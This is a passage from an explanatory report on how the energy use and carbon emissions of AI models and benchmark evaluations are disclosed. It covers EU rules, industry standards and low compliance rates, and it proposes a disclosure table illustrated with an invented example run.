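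Developers can choose to report emissions on a model's Hugging Face model card, the page that describes the model. The entry has fields for grams of CO2, the source of the estimate, the type of training, the location and the hardware. It covers only training and has no separate field for evaluation runs.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. Developers who don't know the consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

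The EU AI Act will do little to help the public compare models. Developers must give the documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it, and most open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The annex requires energy use, not CO2e, and doesn't specify whether to include evaluation. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires large data centres to report energy use for the whole site, not for each model or task.

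Technical standards are also incomplete. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, publishes a formula called Software Carbon Intensity:

score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ units of work

The wider estimate for GritLM-7B, which includes manufacture, was 2.24 kg, or an average of 55 g for each of the benchmark's 41 tasks. The formula makes the unit explicit, but results are comparable only if people choose the same unit and count the same equipment. Luccioni and colleagues reported in 2025 that the foundation, the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD were all working on standards, and that formal standards could take years.

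International efforts remain voluntary. France and two UN agencies launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI in February 2025, and 37 companies joined. The coalition provides guides and measurement tools. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) considers ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and recommends labels and indicators instead.

Compliance is low almost everywhere that researchers have checked:

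| What researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019 | One measured energy; none reported emissions |
| 5,285 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | About 40% reported computing costs; about 1% mentioned environmental impact |
| More than 2 million Hugging Face repositories, 2025 | 2,422 had an emissions entry (about 0.1%) |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, May 2025 | 2% went through models with published energy or emissions figures |

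OpenRouter is a service that gives users access to many companies' models, and the last row covers its 20 most-used models.

Many Hugging Face repositories are copies or conversions that involved no new training, so the 0.1% figure understates how many developers disclose emissions. But *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) had already found that the share of models with emissions data had stalled. McGinness and colleagues used a language model to read the NeurIPS 2025 papers, some of which were theoretical and had no experiments to report. The 1% figure represents only about 50 papers, so a few dozen reading errors could change it considerably, though it would still be very low.

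### What a usable disclosure contains

Morand and colleagues propose a standard table for training that lists the running time, the type and number of chips, the server, how busy the hardware was, and the data centre's type, efficiency and location. Luccioni and colleagues also ask for the electricity source, the uncertainty and the method of dividing shared energy. An evaluation needs a few more details because answer length and batch size strongly affect its energy use. The entries below describe an invented run.

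| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and benchmark | Names and exact versions; all 41 tasks |
| Settings | 16-bit precision, batch size 32, software version |
| Amount of work | Number of texts; input and output tokens counted separately |
| Hardware and time | One H100, not shared, for 2 hours |
| Energy and its source | GPU 1.10 kWh (counter); processor 0.12 kWh (counter); memory 0.08 kWh (estimated) |
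| Measurement tool | CodeCarbon 3.3.3, machine mode |
| Data-centre overhead | PUE of 1.2, not yet included in the energy above |
| Location and carbon intensity | Iowa, 352 g/kWh, annual grid average |
| Emissions | 0.5 to 0.8 kg CO2e |
| Left out | Network, standby machines, manufacture |
| Other runs | Two failed attempts, 0.9 kWh |

The logged energy is 1.30 kWh, or 1.56 kWh with the data centre's overhead. At 352 g/kWh, that gives 0.55 kg, the low end of the range. The high end assumes that the tool missed 30% of the server's electricity. Anyone who disagrees with that assumption, or has a better figure for Iowa's grid, can recalculate the result.

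The carbon intensity should be that of the local grid, even if the data centre buys clean-energy certificates. Luccioni and colleagues argue that location-based accounting should be mandatory for AI, because companies can use certificates to significantly under-report their emissions. Evaluators can show the effect of these purchases in a second, labelled figure.

Filling in such a table by hand for every task would take too long, but benchmark software can record most of the values automatically. CodeCarbon already logs each component's energy use, the running time, the hardware and the location, and MTEB could store these values beside the emissions figure it already publishes. The evaluator would then only need to add what the software can't detect, such as the data centre's PUE, the source of the power readings and any failed runs.
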